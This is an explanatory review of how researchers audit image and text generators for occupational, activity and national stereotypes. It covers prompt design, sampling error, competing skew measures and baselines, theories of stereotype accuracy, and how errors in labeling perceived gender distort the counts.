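# Testing generative models for stereotypes about occupations, activities and nationalities

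## How the test works and where it came from

Generative models produce pictures or text from a written request, called a prompt. To test a model for stereotypes, researchers ask it for a person who has a certain job, does a certain activity or comes from a certain country. They leave out details such as gender, ethnicity or dress, then count how often the model's output shows each variation. The counts are often lopsided, but they are hard to interpret because the world is lopsided too. Most nurses in the United States are women and most pilots are men, so a model that shows them that way may be repeating a stereotype or reflecting the actual workforce.

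### One test, carried through

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran the prompt "a photo of a programmer" and four rewordings of it through four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download. They generated 20 images per wording, or 100 per model, and used a face-analysis program to label each figure a man or a woman. The four models produced 100, 98, 97 and 100 images of men. Women hold 22% of programming jobs in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Gupta and Brown used for comparison. That real share is the *base rate*, and even the model with the most women fell 19 percentage points short of it.

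The request is an *underspecified prompt*, meaning that it names the job but not the trait under study. *A Friendly Face* (2023), an early study of image generators, used the word "under-specified" in its subtitle. Researchers usually create such prompts from a *prompt template*, a sentence with a gap, such as "a photo of a ...". They fill the gap with one job after another, so that only the job changes.

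An image model of this kind starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the *random seed*. With the same prompt and settings, the model produces the same picture each time unless the seed changes. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every model and job. Researchers testing text models get repeated samples by sending separate requests. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) requested written profiles of workers in 41 jobs, up to 10,000 per job from each language model. They sent every request in a fresh context because a model with access to its earlier profiles might start balancing them.

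The programmer count shows that these four models almost always depict a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender. It doesn't establish why they do this, or whether a user could get a woman by asking for one.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested that last point by writing three prompts for each scene, one neutral, one naming the stereotyped attribute and one naming its opposite. For "a mover helping with relocation", the model Qwen-Image produced a man. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it still produced a man in every image they sampled. In the scenes with the strongest defaults, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded in 97% of images and requests that went against it in 54%, so a strong default can get in the way of an explicit request. These rates do not describe prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues picked scenes that Qwen-Image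 stereotyped. But OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which was not used to select the scenes, scored slightly higher than Qwen-Image for stereotyping on the same neutral prompts.

### Why one image shows almost nothing

A single picture of a man is weak evidence about a model, because even a model that produces men only 3% of the time will sometimes produce a man. Testers therefore generate many images and calculate the margin of error as they would for an opinion poll. For a share *p* counted over *n* images, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a share of 50%, that is 9.8 percentage points with 100 images and 21.9 points with 20. So if 50 of 100 images show men, the model's long-run share could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 60%, and if 10 of 20 do, it could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 72%.

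The programmer result holds despite this. If a run of 100 images contains no women, the model's long-run share of women could still be as high as about 4%, but that is far below the 22% in the workforce. Gupta and Brown also generated 20 images of programmers with GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, and 80% were men, compared with 78% of the workforce. Twenty images are too few to show that this model matches the workforce, because the interval is about 18 percentage points each way and a model that drew men 95% of the time would fit inside it. Gupta and Brown call the comparison preliminary.

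The interval covers only variation between random seeds, but results also depend on the template's wording, so an audit that uses a single sentence measures only the model's response to that sentence. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) includes a small test of the image generator Midjourney on 67 jobs, with one image per job for each of two styles of prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of images when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when it described what the worker does. With so few images per job, these totals support conclusions only about jobs in general. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men varied across their five wordings with a standard deviation of 10 to 13 points on average, depending on the model. Some of that variation must be noise, since with 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job that the model shows as male half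 the time.

*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, points out that the figures in generated images depict nobody and have no inherent gender or ethnicity. Labels such as "man" and "woman" therefore refer to *perceived gender*, which, like *perceived ethnicity*, is a trait that a viewer or a classifier reads into a figure. *A Friendly Face* accordingly told its annotators that the people were not real and asked them to label only surface characteristics. Assigning these traits, a step called *attribution*, can introduce errors of its own.

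### Naming a job and naming a country

In the programmer test, researchers fix a role and observe who appears in it. They also do the reverse, naming a nationality and observing the clothes, objects, surroundings and social status that the model adds. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used the template "Person from X country doing Y activity" for 16 countries and generated 25 Stable Diffusion images per prompt. The images showed Americans, Britons and Australians dressed for the activity. People from the other 13 countries wore much the same outfit whatever the activity. For example, some Egyptians wore a pharaoh's headcloth while cooking or sitting on a plane.

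Image models also stereotype objects, backgrounds and social status. *Culture in Action* (2025) lists the details that models overdo when a prompt combines a country with an activity, such as minarets behind every Turkish celebration, or batik and large bamboo decorations at Indonesian meals. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reported that prompts naming a race or nationality led Stable Diffusion to produce images of poverty, malnourishment and subordination.

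Most of the evidence concerns jobs. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found 32 on gender, 23 of which looked at occupations, compared with six on geography and culture. One reason may be that governments publish the gender and ethnicity of people in each job, but no statistical office records what Indonesians wear for different activities. Ghosh and colleagues did without such records by comparing a model's images with one another. If the clothes stay the same when the activity changes, something is wrong.

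### Before image generators

Psychologists gave children a very similar test decades earlier. Between 1966 and 1977, they asked 4,807 schoolchildren, most of them in the United States and Canada, to draw a scientist, and 28 drew a woman. *The Development of Children's Gender-Science Stereotypes* (Miller, Nolla and colleagues, 2018) pooled 78 American studies of this kind and found that children drew 73% of scientists as male on average, and that they drew women more often in later decades.

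They also describe comparing occupations as a check, which can be applied to generative models too. In one study, 206 children drew a scientist, a veterinarian and a teacher, and the shares of men were 66%, 40% and 25% respectively. These differences show that the children were not simply drawing men out of habit. The same comparison is needed to rule out that explanation when a model returns 97 male programmers. However, a thousand generated images come from a single system rather than from a thousand children.

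In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson applied the method to a search engine in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* and added the comparison with labor statistics that later audits adopted. They downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 jobs in July 2013 and paid three people to label the gender of whoever appeared in each picture. They then dropped the jobs whose pictures were hard to label, which left 45. They dropped firefighters, for example, because so many of the pictures showed dark silhouettes, which some labelers marked as male anyway.

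Kay and colleagues looked for two distortions. One is a *shift*, in which a group's share rises or falls across all jobs. They found a modest shift against women, so that a job whose workforce is 50% women would show about 45% women in the search results (95% interval 39% to 48%). The other is *exaggeration*, in which jobs that are already skewed come out more skewed. The evidence for exaggeration was weaker, with a somewhat better statistical fit when it was included (p = 0.06). The two effects add up in male-dominated jobs but roughly cancel in female-dominated ones, where the search results looked about right. An auditor who checked only nurses and librarians could therefore have concluded that the search engine had no gender skew.

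The other three studies in the paper examined viewers. In one, people rated pictures of men and women in each job on eight adjectives. They rated pictures that matched the job's majority gender as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and as less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues called the extreme case the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualized caricatures among the pictures of women in that trade. They could not tell whether the pictures were worse or the raters were prejudiced. Counting the men and women in the pictures would not reveal the difference in either case.

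In the next study, participants saw sets of eight pictures, rearranged from real search results to vary the mix of men and women, and chose one picture for a business presentation. They tended to choose a picture that matched the job's majority gender, with no general preference for men or for women. They also rated a set as a better search result when most of its pictures showed the job's majority gender. A company that tunes its search engine to please users would therefore have some incentive to exaggerate a job's gender imbalance.

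The last experiment tested whether the pictures change beliefs. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in various jobs. Their estimates were fairly accurate, accounting for about 72% of the variation in the real figures. Two weeks later they saw a manipulated set of results and estimated again. The new estimates depended mostly on their earlier opinions, but the pictures accounted for about 7% of the new estimate, so a set with 50 percentage points more women raised it by about three and a half points. Participants answered right after seeing the pictures, so the experiment measured only an immediate effect. Kay and colleagues suggest, by analogy with research on television, that the effects of repeated exposure could add up, but they did not test this.

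They closed with three ways in which a designer could set the gender mix of search results:

- The *stereotype model* exaggerates the existing majority, which users may rate as higher quality.
- The *reality model* matches labor statistics.
- The *balanced model* shows men and women equally, or closer to equally, whatever the workforce looks like.

Kay and colleagues declined to choose among these standards, and the choice remains open. Van der Linden and colleagues, who extended the scheme to five patterns for their audit of language models, treat labor statistics as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal. If a generative model shows 97 men among 100 programmers, the choice hardly matters, because the result misses both the real share and an equal one. If it shows 78 men, the choice matters a great deal, because the result is exactly right under the reality model but heavily skewed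 under the balanced one, and more sampling cannot settle which verdict is correct.

A model's outputs can also be compared with its own training data instead of labor statistics. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using a model that labeled photographs with an activity and the person performing it. They examined 212 human activities. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but only 16% when the model labeled photographs it had not seen before. (The abstract's figures, 33% and 68%, are the gaps between women's and men's shares in the training photographs and in the model's labels.) Zhao and colleagues called this *bias amplification*, here meaning a larger skew in the outputs than in the training data. The amplification averaged 5 percentage points across all activities and about 7 points for activities that were strongly skewed to begin with.

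They also tried to reduce the amplification by constraining the whole batch of predictions so that the gender ratio of each activity stayed close to its ratio in the training data. The constraint cut the average amplification for activities by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, although the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in the measure. It mixes two kinds of error, since a drop in male cooks could mean that the model mistook men for women or that it failed to recognize cooking when a man was doing it. It also ignores how common each group is overall. In a second set of photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used, men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as a male object. But men made up about 71% of the whole collection, so they were less common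 around ovens than elsewhere. The model also labeled too many people as men overall (75.6%). When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cutoff so that this figure matched the actual share, the average amplification on those photographs fell from 4 percentage points to 0.1. Nearly all of the amplification had come from the overall shift toward men, and very little from exaggerated links between gender and particular objects. They did not rerun the cooking example, which comes from the other dataset.

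*DALL-Eval* (2022), which introduced the evaluation of social bias for text-to-image models, looked for skews in gender and skin tone across many generated images. It had to use many because a generated image, unlike a photograph given to a recognition model, has no real person to check it against. A single picture of a male programmer is therefore not a mistake, and a skew appears only when someone compares the whole collection with a chosen reference.

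## Measures of skew and what they compare with

Once researchers have counted the men and women in a model's outputs, they need a formula to turn the count into a measure of skew. Most formulas compare the outputs with an equal split, the real workforce or the model's training data. The same outputs can look good by one formula and bad by another, as two invented jobs show:

- Job A is 80% men in the workforce, 90% men in the training images and 95% men in the outputs.
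- Job B is 87% women in the workforce and 70% women in the outputs. Its share in the training images is unknown.

Let G be a group's percentage of the generated outputs, W its percentage of the workforce and T its percentage of the training images.

### Measures for a single job

The simplest measure is the distance from *parity*, an equal share for every group. With two groups, the distance is |G − 50|, which is 45 points for job A and 20 for job B. The model seems to do well on job B because its outputs are closer to parity than the real workforce is.

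The *workforce gap*, G − W, reverses the ranking. Compared with the workforce, the model over-represents men by 15 points in job A and by 17 points in job B. Because the gap is signed, it also shows that both skews are towards men.

With more than two groups, an auditor has to combine several gaps. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps. It equals the share of figures that would have to change group for the outputs to match the reference. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) sums the squared gaps, which gives large gaps more weight.

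*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measures *bias amplification* relative to the training data as |G − 50| − |T − 50|. The result is positive when the outputs are further from an even split than the training images. For job A it is 45 − 40, or 5 points. So 10 points of the job's 15-point workforce gap were already in the training images, and the other 5 appeared in generation. Calculating the figure for job B would require its training share, and many companies keep their training data private.

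The formula fails when the majority gender changes between the training images and the outputs. If women make up 70% of the training images for a job and 30% of the outputs, both shares are 20 points from an even split, so the amplification is zero despite a change of 40 points. Seshadri and colleagues exclude such jobs from their average.

None of these formulas distinguishes a stereotype from any other skew. *OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) argues that a model drawing mostly female doctors is biased but not stereotyping, because the stereotype of a doctor is a man. Its stereotype score is max(0, G − W), where both shares refer to the stereotyped trait, and a stereotype counts as present when the score reaches a chosen margin. Job A scores 15 for the stereotype "men". Job B scores zero for "women", because G (70%) is less than W (87%). It would score 17 for "men",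 but an auditor would see that only by testing for a stereotype that few people hold about a job done mostly by women.

The result therefore depends on which traits the auditor tests. Dehdashtian and colleagues ask a language model to list candidate traits, and they acknowledge that stereotypes are subjective and change over time. Their printed formula for estimating G is also flawed, because it multiplies the classifier's probabilities across all the images, which does not give a share. If 60 of 100 images show men and the classifier is 90% sure of each label, the formula gives almost exactly 100% instead of the correct 60%, which a plain count would give.

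*Entropy* measures how evenly the outputs are spread across groups. The formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is one group's share as a fraction. Entropy is 0 when every figure belongs to the same group. It is highest when all shares are equal, reaching 1 for two groups and 2 for four. Entropy does not depend on which group is larger, so outputs with 95% women have the same entropy as outputs with 95% men.

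Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, use entropy divided by its maximum as a fairness score. This makes parity the ideal, because only equal shares give the highest score. Van der Linden and colleagues instead compare the entropy of a model's outputs with that of the real workforce.

| Measure | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from parity, outputs | 45 | 20 |
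| Distance from parity, workforce | 30 | 37 |
| Workforce gap for men | +15 | +17 |
| Amplification relative to training data | +5 | unknown |
| Same formula, relative to the workforce | +15 | −17 |
| OASIS score for "men" | 15 | 17 |
| OASIS score for "women" | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy, outputs | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Entropy, workforce | 0.72 | 0.56 |

These numbers don't determine how much skew is too much. In a survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) distinguish *target fairness*, where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, from *threshold fairness*, where they also set a limit for passing. They found that most studies set no such limit. Applying a limit also requires enough images. For a job that is 80% men, it takes about 250 images to reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points, so an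 auditor with 100 images could not reliably enforce a 5-point tolerance.

### The commonest worker and the whole workforce

If 80% of workers in job A are men, guessing "man" for a randomly chosen worker is right 80% of the time. Guessing "man" at random in 80% of cases and "woman" in the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so "man" is the best single guess. But a model that follows this rule for every picture misrepresents the workforce, because it draws 1,000 men in 1,000 pictures, while a matching sample of real workers would include 200 women.

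Van der Linden and colleagues call such output *modal*, after the statistical term for the most common value, and call output spread across groups *distributional*. To tell the two apart, they report both the most common group's share of the outputs and the entropy. Modal output can be appropriate for a factual question about the typical worker, which calls for one answer, unlike an open-ended request for a picture.

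Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that a model could match the workforce's proportions of men and women by drawing the same man and the same woman over and over. OASIS therefore includes a second score, which uses numerical descriptions of the images to measure how much they vary along the stereotyped trait.

### Shift and exaggeration across many jobs

A gap for one job can't separate a shift from exaggeration, so researchers fit a line through many jobs. They use odds rather than percentages, because a straight line through percentages could run past 100%. If a group's share is *p*, written as a fraction, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the logarithm of the odds is the *log-odds*. The line is

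log-odds of the output share = α + β × log-odds of the workforce share.

The intercept α measures the shift, and the slope β measures the exaggeration. When α = 0 and β = 1, the outputs match the workforce exactly.

A slope of 2 squares the odds. In a job that is 80% men, the odds of a man are 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. A job that is 50% men stays at 50% because its odds are 1 to 1, while one that is 20% men falls to 6%. A shift multiplies the odds by the same factor in every job. If it doubles the odds of a man, 50% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 89%.

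Jobs A and B show why the distinction matters. Taken separately, the model seems to exaggerate the imbalance in job A and reduce it in job B. But the line through both points, using men's shares, has a slope of only 1.15 and an intercept of 1.35, which would turn a balanced workforce into 79% men. A single shift toward men explains most of both results. (Two points always fit a line perfectly, so a real audit needs dozens of jobs.)

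Van der Linden and colleagues, who classify a slope of 2 as moderate exaggeration, center the line on each group's median share across jobs instead of on 50%. This changes what exaggeration means for small groups. If a group has a median share of 10%, a slope of 2 and no shift at the median, a job where it holds 20% of positions comes out at 36%, and one where it holds 5% comes out at 2%. The difference between the jobs grows, but the group's share rises in the first job even though it is a minority there. If the line were centered on 50%, the same slope would cut that 20% to 6%.

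### Stereotypes as exaggerations of real differences

Economists have proposed a theory of human stereotypes that produces this kind of exaggeration. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge a trait as typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere. Bordalo and colleagues measure this with the *representativeness* ratio:

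R = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of a comparison group with the trait.

In their model, traits with high ratios come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. In one version, a person multiplies each trait's true share by its ratio R raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At θ = 0 the beliefs are accurate, and the distortion grows with θ.

Bordalo and colleagues' main example is the belief that Floridians are old. In the 2010 census figures they use, 17.4% of Florida residents were 65 or over, compared with 13.1% of the US population. The ratio is 1.33, the highest of any age group. The largest group in Florida was people aged 20 to 44, at 31.7%, but its ratio is 0.94 because its share of the national population was slightly larger. With θ = 1, a person would put the share of older Floridians at about 23%. To believe that most Floridians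 are 65 or over, they would need a θ of about 5.

For a trait with two values, such as man or woman, this formula gives a straight line with a slope of 1 + θ on the log-odds scale, as long as the comparison group stays the same. If half of that group are men, θ = 1 gives the slope of 2 that turns 80% into 94%.

A person's guess depends heavily on the comparison group. If someone compares job A, at 80% men, with trades that are 95% men, women are now the distinctive group, with a ratio of 4. With θ = 1, the person would guess that only 46% of the workers in job A are men. Bordalo and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a laboratory by showing participants the same set of everyday objects next to different comparison sets. When only the comparison changed, participants' estimates moved toward whatever had become distinctive. In two surveys about American politics, people also exaggerated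 the differences between Democrats and Republicans, especially on issues where the ratio was more extreme.

The model separates mild errors from severe ones according to how common the distinctive trait is within the group. Blond hair is both distinctive of Swedes and common among them, so the stereotype is a fairly good guide. Red hair is distinctive of the Irish, but only about 10% of them have it. When one gender holds most of the jobs in an occupation, the gender stereotype resembles the Swedish case. When a prompt names a nationality, the clothing in the image can resemble the Irish case or be even less typical. Stable Diffusion, for example, put pharaohs' headcloths on Egyptians on planes.

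Bordalo and colleagues were describing human memory, and they note that people also recall what is simply frequent or familiar. A slope of 2 in a generative model therefore doesn't show that the same process produced it, since skewed training images could produce the same slope. Other researchers have nonetheless applied the theory to algorithms. *Fairness in representation* (2019) used the ratio to model how an algorithm might stereotype a minority, and *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applied it to language models' beliefs about political parties.

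### Whether stereotypes have to be wrong

In this theory stereotypes distort real differences, but psychologists disagree about how inaccurate people's stereotypes are. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, the social psychologist Jussim points to more than 50 studies that compared people's beliefs about groups with data such as census figures. Nearly all of the correlations with the real figures exceeded 0.5 when researchers averaged the beliefs of many people, as did about half of the correlations for individuals. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim makes exceptions for political stereotypes, which generally exaggerate real differences, and for stereotypes of national character, which often fail to match the results of personality tests.

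High correlations don't rule out exaggeration. If people believed that three jobs with 20%, 50% and 80% men had 6%, 50% and 94%, their beliefs would correlate perfectly with the truth but be 14 points off for two of the jobs. An auditor who reports only the correlation between a model's outputs and labor statistics would miss the same error.

The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that Jussim's evidence concerns the wrong kind of belief. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. Such *generic* beliefs depend only loosely on how common a trait is. In one study that Bian and Cimpian cite, people's generic beliefs predicted their expectations about an unfamiliar individual better than their percentage estimates did. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, people can estimate percentages accurately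 and still hold inaccurate stereotypes.

Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that someone can agree Alaska is cold without thinking it is cold everywhere every day. He also argues that if people had no grasp of the statistics, the correlations would be near zero. Jussim has the better evidence on people's numerical estimates, but Bian and Cimpian's distinction still matters for generated images because a picture contains no percentage. A thousand images can match the labor statistics, but each user sees only one or two and may take them as a general statement about who does the job.

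The dispute also affects what counts as a stereotype. Jussim argues that if only inaccurate beliefs qualified, researchers would have to prove a belief wrong before calling it a stereotype. The philosopher Beeghly (2021), in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, also rejects the idea that stereotypes are false by definition. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines stereotyping without any test of accuracy. An utterance counts if it presents members of a group as sharing a trait that sets them apart from others, and treats that trait as a sign of who really belongs.

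OASIS defines stereotypes more narrowly. Dehdashtian and colleagues cite Bordalo and colleagues for the idea that stereotypes are generalized beliefs, then interpret "generalized" as exceeding the true share. But Bordalo and colleagues list "the Dutch are tall" as a roughly accurate stereotype. A score of zero therefore means that a model does not overstate a trait, but the model may still be stereotyping by broader definitions.

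Some philosophers go further and argue that an accurate generalization can wrong someone. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter named Spencer who expects a black diner to tip less than his white diners. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner even though he cites real studies showing a difference in average tips and is neither hostile nor careless with the evidence.

Her opponents say that Spencer does nothing wrong unless he acts on the belief, for example by giving worse service. They add that people can't choose their beliefs, and that calling this one racist weakens the word. Basu answers that racism comes in degrees, and that people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them. But she asks readers to grant that Spencer seems to commit a wrong and then looks for an explanation, so her argument will not persuade someone who doesn't grant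 that.

The argument also needs adapting for generative models. A generated figure isn't a real person and can't be wronged as a diner can, so any harm would fall on people such as viewers or workers in the job. The point about where the statistics come from carries over most easily. Basu also discusses a restaurant where 90% of the valets are black. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* uses a similar case to argue that unjust social structures shape the regularities people observe. A model that drew valets as black 90% of the time would be accurate about such a restaurant, but if discrimination had kept black workers out of other jobs, the model would also be reproducing the effects of that discrimination.

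No measure of skew is likely to capture every objection to stereotyping. Puddifoot (2026, *Book Review*) describes a 2025 book in which Beeghly argues that stereotyping can involve prejudice, disrespect, harm or unequal freedom, and that no single wrong is present in every case. Puddifoot finds the account compelling but objects that it gives people no way to settle disagreements about particular cases.

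### The case for and against each reference

The best argument for parity is that it does not build past discrimination into the standard. *FairT2I* (2025) presents a method for rebalancing images that can use employment statistics as its target, but warns that these figures partly reflect unequal access to education and jobs. Parity can also widen people's ambitions. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see themselves represented in a job are less likely to think they could do it. Parity also works where no statistics exist. For prompts such as "a smiling person", Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types.

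Parity also has practical problems. With four ethnic groups, each gets 25%, however small its share of the population. If an auditor splits one group in two, each of the five groups gets 20%, so the combined share of the two halves rises from 25% to 40% even though the population hasn't changed. Equal shares can also hide a real inequality by making a segregated job look integrated. Smith and colleagues found that some researchers adopt parity without giving a good reason.

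Base rates are the natural standard for anyone worried that a model will give people false beliefs about the workforce. They are public and checkable, and comparing a model's output with them separates what the model has changed from what was already true. If pictures influence people's estimates of who does a job, as Kay and colleagues found for search results, a model that matches the workforce should mislead its users least.

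The main objection to using labor statistics as a baseline is that an accurate picture can make an unjust situation look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues raise this concern even though they use such a baseline. The choice of workforce also matters. Nizam and Davis let users choose American or worldwide figures, which can differ sharply, since most American doctors are white and most of the world's doctors are not. The US figures that van der Linden and colleagues used do not report non-binary workers, or combinations such as black women. The ethnic categories in those figures also overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Language models usually assign each person a single category, which can make a group look under-represented even when the model favors no group.

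A developer needs the training data as a reference to find out where a skew came from, but it is a poor standard for judging the result. If job A's outputs had stayed at 90% men, the amplification would have been zero, but men would still have been over-represented by 10 points. Seshadri and colleagues note that merely preserving a bias may be undesirable, and show that the measured amplification depends heavily on which training images the researcher counts.

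A target can also fall between these standards. *FairT2I* has a temperature setting that moves the target closer to equal shares as the temperature rises. Under the usual formula, a temperature of 1 keeps the real shares and a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so that 80% men becomes 67%. Halving the log-odds gives a slope of one half, whereas exaggeration gives a slope above 1. The setting is a principled way to compromise, but the tester still has to choose the temperature.

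Some researchers leave the choice of target distribution to others. *FairGen* (2025) offers a method for reaching any chosen distribution and treats which one is fair as outside its scope. Nizam and Davis ask users to declare a target, then check the outputs against it. Declaring the target opens it to challenge, but a model can still score perfectly against a bad one, which Nizam and Davis do not claim to prevent.

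Auditors can let readers challenge a similar choice by publishing each job's output share alongside its reference share. With job B's output share of 70% and reference share of 87%, readers can calculate the 20-point distance from parity or the 17-point gap from the base rate, whichever they prefer, but they could calculate neither from a stereotype score of zero.

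## How gender and ethnicity are read off generated images

Workers in a labor survey state their own gender and ethnicity, but a person or a program has to label a generated figure by its appearance. Labeling errors can change a group's published share by several percentage points. They also tend to understate the share of women, because programs mistake women for men more often than men for women.

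### From picture to label

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had more than three million images to label, 200 from each of five models for each of 3,217 prompts. They used a four-step procedure:

1. An object detector called YOLOv10 drew a box around each person.
2. The researchers cropped the image to each box.
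3. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, labeled each crop "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, since such models can favor a particular letter in a multiple-choice question.
4. They discarded images that showed no person, nobody of clear gender, or both a man and a woman.

They also dropped a prompt for any model that had fewer than 100 usable images left. About 71% of the images remained.

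Cropping matters because the setting of a picture reveals the job. If a labeling program receives the whole image, it may label a half-hidden figure a man because there is a truck in the background. The count then mixes the program's stereotypes with the generator's. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites research in which background colors predicted gender even after the researchers had removed the person from the picture. Cropping removes most of the background and, when a picture shows several figures, ties each label to one of them. But helmets, scrubs and tools remain in the cropped image, so a program can still guess gender from the job.

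### People, face classifiers, CLIP and multimodal judges

Researchers usually check classification programs against labels from human annotators. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025), Lyu, Yang and colleagues had two people label 6,000 images from three generators. Three of the researchers first worked out the labeling rules on 150 sample images. After labeling, the annotators discussed their disagreements and set aside any image they could not settle. Their initial agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who each labeled 90% of images as men at random would agree on 82% of them.

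Human labeling is slow, so large audits use software to label the images. Face classifiers such as DeepFace and FairFace find a face and assign it a gender and an ethnic category. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can label an image by measuring which of several phrases it matches most closely, such as "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". Auditors can also use a multimodal model as a judge by asking it a question about the image. Its answer can depend on hair, clothes and posture as well as the face.

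Using CLIP to label the images is partly circular, because many image generators also use CLIP to interpret the prompt, including FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*). If CLIP associates nurses with women, the generator can draw more female nurses, and CLIP can then label an ambiguous nurse a woman, so the audit would overstate the skew. The effect is limited because generators also learn from their own training images and most figures are not ambiguous. Comparing CLIP's labels with human labels can show how much it distorts the results.

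Lyu and colleagues made that comparison for seven labeling programs, but did not test DeepFace. Five of the seven appear below, along with the researchers' own combined method.

| Program | Men labeled correctly | Women labeled correctly | Unclear images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% | 90% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 (multimodal model) | 99% | 88% | 38% |
| FairFace | 99% | 88% | 72% |
| MiVOLO (gender classifier) | 99% | 81% | 15% |
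| Face++ (commercial service) | 98% | 77% | 71% |
| Combined method | 99% | 92% | 83% |

All of the programs were less accurate on women. If exactly half the people a generator drew were women, the measured share would be about 46% with CLIP, 45% with FairFace and 39% with Face++. CLIP did well on clear images, so its shared history with the generators did not cause large errors overall, though errors for particular jobs might not show in an average. But CLIP labeled every image, including those with no person in them. The combined method therefore uses a face detector to remove images without a clear face, drops those with a second prominent person, crops the rest and then applies CLIP.

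Accuracy can also vary by ethnicity. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three face classifiers, including DeepFace and FairFace, on Stable Diffusion images and found disparities across combinations of gender and race. An error rate for women as a whole may therefore be wrong for women of a particular race.

### How labeling errors change a count

Suppose that 5% of the figures in a large batch are women. A classifier labels 90% of the women as women (its *true-positive rate*) and also labels 10% of the men as women (its *false-positive rate*). The correctly labeled women make up 4.5% of the batch and the mislabeled men make up 9.5%, so the classifier labels 14% of the figures as women. This is nearly three times the real share, even though 90% of the labels are right. If half the figures were women, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the classifier would label 50% of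 the figures as women.

An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

corrected share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, (14 − 10) / (90 − 10) gives 5%.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) derived this correction and tested it on hand-labeled images, with about 9,000 faces from each of two generators trained on celebrity portraits and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, one of the portrait generators. A classifier with about 97% accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 5%, and one with 86% accuracy estimated it at 53.2%, a relative error of 17%. The correction brought the two estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

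For Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier, the relative errors ranged from 1.5% to 9.1%. The largest was a difference of only 1.7 percentage points, with CLIP reporting 20.3% women when the real figure was 18.6%. Changing the prompt from "the face of one person" to "the face of a person" had a far bigger effect, raising the share of women from 22.6% to 54.8%. Labeling errors matter more when researchers compare two similar systems. Teo and colleagues point to an earlier method for making generators fairer that reported a 2.35% improvement, less than half the smallest error they measured for the portrait generators.

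The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the false-positive rate in the example were 5% instead of 10%, the corrected share would roughly double, to 10.6%. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates on real celebrity portraits and found that they applied well to generated faces. But those images were close-ups, and the rates could be quite different for a welder in a mask.

The formula also assumes the same error rates for every job. If a classifier associates toolboxes with men, it will mislabel women more often in images of mechanics than in images of librarians, and applying the same correction to both jobs will not remove that difference.

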